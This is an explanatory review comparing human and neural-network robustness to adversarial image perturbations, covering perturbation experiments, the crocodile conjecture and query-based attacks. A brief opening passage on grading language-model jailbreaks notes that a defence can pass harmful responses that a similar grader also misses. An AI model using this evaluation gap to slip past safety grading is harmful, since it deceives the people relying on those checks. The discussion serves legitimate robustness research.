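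The human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Fewer attacks would count as successful under a definition based on actual damage, but labellers would then need to know whether the instructions work. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts find this hard to judge for something like a bomb.

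A human rater can misread a written policy and so be wrong about what counts as harmful. The standard becomes circular again if the grader's verdict defines harm, because the grader then cannot be wrong. Rando and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem, in which a defence filters responses with a model similar to the grader. The defence can score almost perfectly while letting through every harmful response that both models miss.

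### What fixes the correct answer

| Domain | What fixes the correct answer | Whether people can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The words spoken, while they remain recognisable | Yes, by mishearing them |
| Reviews | The writer's rating for the original, readers for the altered text | Yes for the original; for the altered text, only by disagreeing with other readers |
| Loan applications | Whether the applicant repays | Yes |
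| Malware | What the program does when it runs | Yes |
| Language models | The developer's policy, as raters or graders apply it | Yes, unless their verdict defines what is harmful |

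## Whether machines are less robust than people

People can be wrong about a spoken word, a loan or a program, because something other than their own judgement fixes the correct answer. Altered photographs usually lack such an independent standard, which makes it hard to test the common claim that machines are less robust than people. The claim also combines four different ones:

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
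|---|---|---|
| People are not fooled by changes they cannot perceive | True by definition | Nothing, if "perceive" covers any change that shifts people's answers |
| Perturbations computed against a machine rarely fool people | Tested, and true of ordinary networks | Perturbations that change people's answers as well |
| No perturbation below a small norm limit fools people | Open | A single such perturbation |
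| People would still be more robust if attackers had equal access to them | Untested | A search aimed at people that works as well as one aimed at a network |

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. The panda picture, for example, shows that people can ignore a change computed against GoogLeNet, but not that they could ignore every other change of that size.

### Attacks aimed at another observer

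Most comparisons of people and machines show people pictures that an attacker made to fool one particular network. A second network can also do well on such pictures, as a newly trained one did on Nakkiran's pictures. The second network looks about as robust as a person if it is tested only on those pictures, but an attack aimed at it would probably succeed.

In the experiment with disagreeing classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, each classifier's agreement with people was about half on images aimed at it and between 64.6% and 72.0% on images aimed only at the others. Being the target therefore lowered agreement by at least 14 percentage points on average, and the search never targeted the human participants.

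This does not explain the whole gap between people and networks. The 17 additional models were not targets either, yet participants agreed with one another much more often than with those models. The models agreed with one another just 67.2% of the time.

People can also predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate how machines would label many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Even strong agreement would not show that people were fooled, because someone can guess that a machine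 will call a striped pattern a school bus without mistaking the pattern for one.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make perturbations that would affect people as well as machines. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also added a first layer to the networks that imitated some of the processing of the human eye by blurring the outer parts of each picture. The perturbations pushed photographs of dogs towards "cat" and photographs of cats towards "dog", and did the same for spiders and snakes and for broccoli and cabbage. No pixel value could change by more than 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

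Thirty-eight people each saw pictures from one or more of these pairs of classes. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "dog" or "cat".

People might do worse on altered pictures simply because noise makes them harder to see. Two further conditions addressed this:

- **Flipped control.** The researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the picture. Two networks that had played no part in the attack changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these pictures. Attacks with the aligned perturbations succeeded against them between 57% and 89% of the time.
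- **Forced error.** Participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, that the researchers had pushed towards one of the two available answers with a limit of 40 steps. Both answers were wrong, so poor image quality gave no reason to prefer the targeted one.

In the forced-error condition, people chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs. Most people also did worse on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped controls: 22 of 35 for dogs and cats, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment and estimates that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

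The experiment shows that people respond to some of the same patterns as networks do, but Wichmann and Geirhos object to reading it as proof that people have adversarial examples. Participants saw the pictures so briefly that they got only about 75% of the clean ones right, and they had to choose between similar classes. The perturbations changed some uncertain choices, which is very different from making someone confidently see a crocodile in a picture of bananas.

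### Why untimed viewers cannot be fooled under this standard

Elsayed and colleagues scored answers against the original label. They expected that people with unlimited time would still give that label, but their evidence was informal. They printed examples for readers to check and emailed 13 participants about one image of a spider that people had often taken for a snake.

Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a version with dogs and cats and no time limit. The 50 participants gave the wrong answer for 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so brief viewing time cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have made more errors on the adversarial pictures because the perturbations covered details that distinguish dogs from cats.

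It is unclear whether all of those untimed answers were mistakes, because people with unlimited time can only be checked against one another. If most of them call an altered cat a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label. By this standard, an attack can fool a minority of untimed viewers but never a majority.

### Small effects in untimed comparisons

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a particular class. This let them measure the influence of the alterations without deciding whether anyone had made a mistake. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always chose the clearer picture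 would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

The 389 participants in this experiment chose the networks' predicted copy about 55% to 57% of the time, averaged over limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The effect grew with the limit. At 2 steps, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, which is slightly but statistically reliably different from chance. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time.

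These percentages understate how much more the network responded than people did. Suppose an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest. A score of 52% would mean following it on 4% of trials, because half the guesses on the other 96% would be right by chance. A score of 85.3% would mean following it on about 71%. Some participants probably didn't pay attention on every trial, but the researchers consider that a minor factor.

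This comparison is fairer than most, because the attack targeted neither the people nor the network they were compared with. It still favours people somewhat, because that network probably had more in common with the attacked networks than people did.

Nobody in the experiment was fooled in the usual sense, because the question had no correct answer. A person could find one copy of an omelette picture slightly more cat-like and still see an omelette. In a separate task with single pictures, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

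The result complicates the claim that people are not fooled by changes they cannot perceive. A change of 2 steps should be invisible according to the formula for the just-noticeable difference, yet it slightly shifted people's choices. People who could compare the copies for as long as they liked may still have seen some differences. If they saw none, the claim is true by definition only if "perceived" includes any change that reliably affects people's answers.

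### Perturbations made with robust networks

Ordinary networks are poor at predicting which perturbations will affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by computing perturbations against adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose from nine categories, including dogs, birds and crabs. They limited the size of the perturbations in L2, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

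In the first experiment, the attack only had to move the network away from the original label. With the most effective robust network and an L2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched that label. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect, and neither did random noise. The published version of the work, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives error rates of 11.6% for clean pictures and 13.4% for pictures with random noise of size 30, a difference within the margin of error.

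The 90% figure does not show that people saw a different animal, because someone who could make out nothing and guessed among the nine categories would miss the original label 89% of the time. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Gaziv and colleagues pushed each picture towards a chosen category. At an L2 size of 30, people selected that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending the original with a real photograph from the chosen category, within the same limit, had almost no effect.

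This contradicts the claim that perturbations computed against a machine rarely fool people, at least if a changed answer counts as being fooled. The claim holds for perturbations computed against ordinary networks, but not for perturbations this large computed against robust networks.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a robust network on the same pictures. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the network's. At sizes in between, the network changed its answer on many pictures that people still labelled as before, so those new answers were mistakes by the human standard.

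Because nobody can attack human vision directly, the comparison used a second copy of the attacked network, trained from a different random start. The copy had the same design and training method, so perturbations probably carried over to it more easily than to people. Part of the factor of two may therefore reflect this similarity rather than a difference in robustness.

### Fooled, or shown a different picture

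If an attack alters a photograph of a dog and most people then see a bird, they may be misreading a picture of a dog, or the attack may have turned it into a picture of a bird. Three findings suggest the second explanation.

In the published version, people's answers to pictures with perturbations of L2 size 20 changed about as often after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. If the perturbations worked only by exploiting a hurried first impression, more time should have reduced the effect. Eight hundred milliseconds is still brief, but it is more than ten times as long as the exposures Elsayed and colleagues used.

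The perturbations also worked when Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a picture of an object. People chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. Noise contains no animal for people to misread, so the perturbation must have supplied something that resembled one.

Similar perturbations can also help people recognise what a picture shows. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to perturb pictures toward the correct category instead of a wrong one. People's accuracy on 16 kinds of animal rose as the perturbation grew to L2 sizes of 10 and 20. In a task with moth species, one visible effect was to enlarge the distinctive spots on a moth's wings. Beginners who trained on enhanced pictures, chosen to start easy and become harder, later did better on unaltered pictures than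 a control group did. The order of the pictures may account for part of that improvement, but the perturbations strengthened features that people can use.

A perturbation that adds the visible features of a bird to a picture of a dog is therefore more like redrawing a 3 as a 5 than like the change to the panda. Viewers who answer "bird" are right under the error-region definition, with people as the oracle, but wrong under the corrupted-instance definition, because the camera photographed a dog. We can't tell from the published rates how many individual pictures had really changed, since some had answers from only two people. It would help to ask untimed viewers both what the picture looks like and what they think the original showed, because someone who answers "a dog that has been altered to look like a bird" has not been fooled.

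Bartoldson and colleagues say the invalid benchmark images fool people, and consider this consistent with the argument that making networks more human-like will not solve adversarial robustness. But if a network gives such an image the same new label as most people do, it has not made an error that needs fixing.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos give the open claim about small perturbations a precise limit in their "crocodile conjecture". It holds that changing each value in their photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 cannot make people see a crocodile.

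The main reason given for the conjecture is that people recognise objects by shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot change an object's shape much. In earlier experiments by Geirhos and others, people and networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always went by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet went by texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it does not rule out that small changes along an object's edges could influence people. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to choose the altered copy whose perturbation contained stronger edges.

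To compare the conjecture with the experiments, the limits have to be on one scale. At 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 size of 0.01 × 388, or 3.9, the largest that the conjecture allows. In the other direction, an L2 size of 30 spread evenly comes to 30/388, or about 0.077 per value:

| Limit | Change per value | Largest L2 size at 224 by 224 pixels | Effect on people |
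|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, lowest | 0.008 | 3.0 | Chose the predicted copy 52% of the time |
| Crocodile conjecture | 0.01 | 3.9 | None that turns bananas into a crocodile, if true |
| Usual ImageNet test | 0.016 | 6.1 | Often noticeable |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, highest | 0.063 | 24 | Few errors on single pictures |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 0.077 if spread evenly | 30 | Chose the target category 60% of the time |
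| Elsayed and colleagues | 0.125 | 49 | More errors after a brief glance |

Spreading a perturbation evenly keeps its largest single change as small as possible, so every perturbation with an L2 size of 30 changes at least one value by 0.077 or more. That is over seven times the conjecture's limit, so the results of Gaziv and colleagues do not refute the conjecture, even if all their participants were fooled.

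Their results at smaller sizes are consistent with the conjecture. With the most effective network, people chose the target category no more than 10% of the time until the L2 size reached about 9. Every perturbation that the conjecture allows has an L2 size of 3.9 or less, so a search within that size could in principle have found one that worked. But the search looked for changes that affected a network, so it may have missed others that would affect people.

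The lowest limit in Veerabadran and colleagues' study falls within the conjecture. It is two steps, the largest change below 0.01 that an 8-bit picture allows. However, their participants judged which copy looked more like a class, and did not mistake one object for another.

Wichmann and Geirhos write that they "would love to be proven wrong" by an experiment in which people must choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the change to the image kept within the limit. They do not specify how often people would have to answer "crocodile", but more than half the time would be a natural requirement. A rise in "crocodile" answers from 0% to 2% would show the kind of influence found in the paired comparisons, but it would not mean that people saw a crocodile.

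No experiment seems to have met these conditions by late 2026. The most recent comparison of people with robust networks, from November 2026, used generated images that did not have to stay near a photograph.

A single successful picture would refute the conjecture, but failed attempts could not prove it, because people can view only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. With changes of up to two steps either way, each value has five possible settings, and the number of possible pictures has more than 105,000 digits.

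### Whether errors in noise imply adversarial examples

There is also a theoretical argument that people must have adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues, who argue that any classifier, human or machine, will have them in a space with many dimensions if it makes mistakes on noisy inputs. The argument uses a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose an observer always gives the same answer to the same picture. Add noise with standard deviation σ to every value of one photograph, and let μ be the share of the resulting pictures that the observer misreads, where μ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within an L2 distance of

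σ · z(1 − μ)

of a misread picture, where z is the function used to calculate d′. If σ is 0.077, which gives the noise an L2 size of about 30, and the observer misreads 1% of the noisy pictures, this distance is about 0.18. That is less than a twentieth of the L2 size that the crocodile conjecture allows.

The argument does not refute the conjecture, because it starts from pictures that are already very noisy and allows any wrong answer. A noisy picture of a banana that people nearly mistake for a lemon would count. People also do not always give the same answer to the same picture. An error rate of 1% might come from lapses of attention spread across all the pictures, without any picture that people reliably misread. If the majority's answer is the standard, there might be no errors at all.

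People's good performance on noisy photographs does not show that they are robust. They could recognise nearly every picture with random noise and still be vulnerable, as ordinary networks are, to a rare combination of changes that such noise is very unlikely to produce.

### What equal access would involve

An attacker with a network's weights can compute gradients to guide the attack, but nobody can compute them for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations for why their perturbations generally did not fool people with unlimited time. People may be more robust than networks, perhaps because the brain's feedback connections correct first impressions, or they may be highly vulnerable to perturbations that attacks on networks do not find. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

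Known attacks also give only an upper limit on anyone's robustness. The experiments with robust networks show that perturbations with an L2 size of 30 can change many human answers, and Gaziv and colleagues expect better models of human vision to find effects that theirs missed. People may therefore be vulnerable to much smaller changes than any found so far. Certificates rule out effective changes below a certain size for some networks, but not for people.

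Recordings from animals come closer to direct access to the visual system. Gaziv and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that individual sites in the monkey visual system were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as units in adversarially trained networks. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes image changes that steer the activity of groups of neurons. These results make hidden weaknesses in human vision more plausible. But changing the activity of some neurons does not necessarily change what an animal or a person recognises, because recognition draws on many neurons together.

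An attack could have equal access to people and machines without using gradients, since some attacks use only an observer's answers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used such a search to make images that classifiers disagree on. The search tried 22 candidate pictures at a time, adjusted to the classifiers' responses, and could run for 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 pictures for each finished image. Participants in the same study took about 20 minutes to judge just over 200 pictures, or roughly six seconds each. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours to guide a full search for a single image. The classifiers also returned exact probabilities, whereas a person gives a choice and perhaps a rough level of confidence, and may answer differently the next time.

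An easier method is to train a network to imitate one person and then attack the network. Wei and colleagues similarly tuned networks to individual participants and made digit-like images that pairs of participants labelled differently. Targeting one person also avoids the problem with untimed viewers, because other people can supply the correct label. If an altered photograph of bananas looked like a crocodile to one person but like bananas to everyone else, that person would be wrong however long they looked.

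A fair test would attack a network under the same restrictions as an attack on people, with the same number of questions and with answers as coarse and unreliable as theirs. If the attack worked on the network but not on people, that would be direct evidence that people are more robust to that kind of search. If it failed on both, the success of gradient attacks on networks would still not show how people would fare against an equally well-informed attacker.
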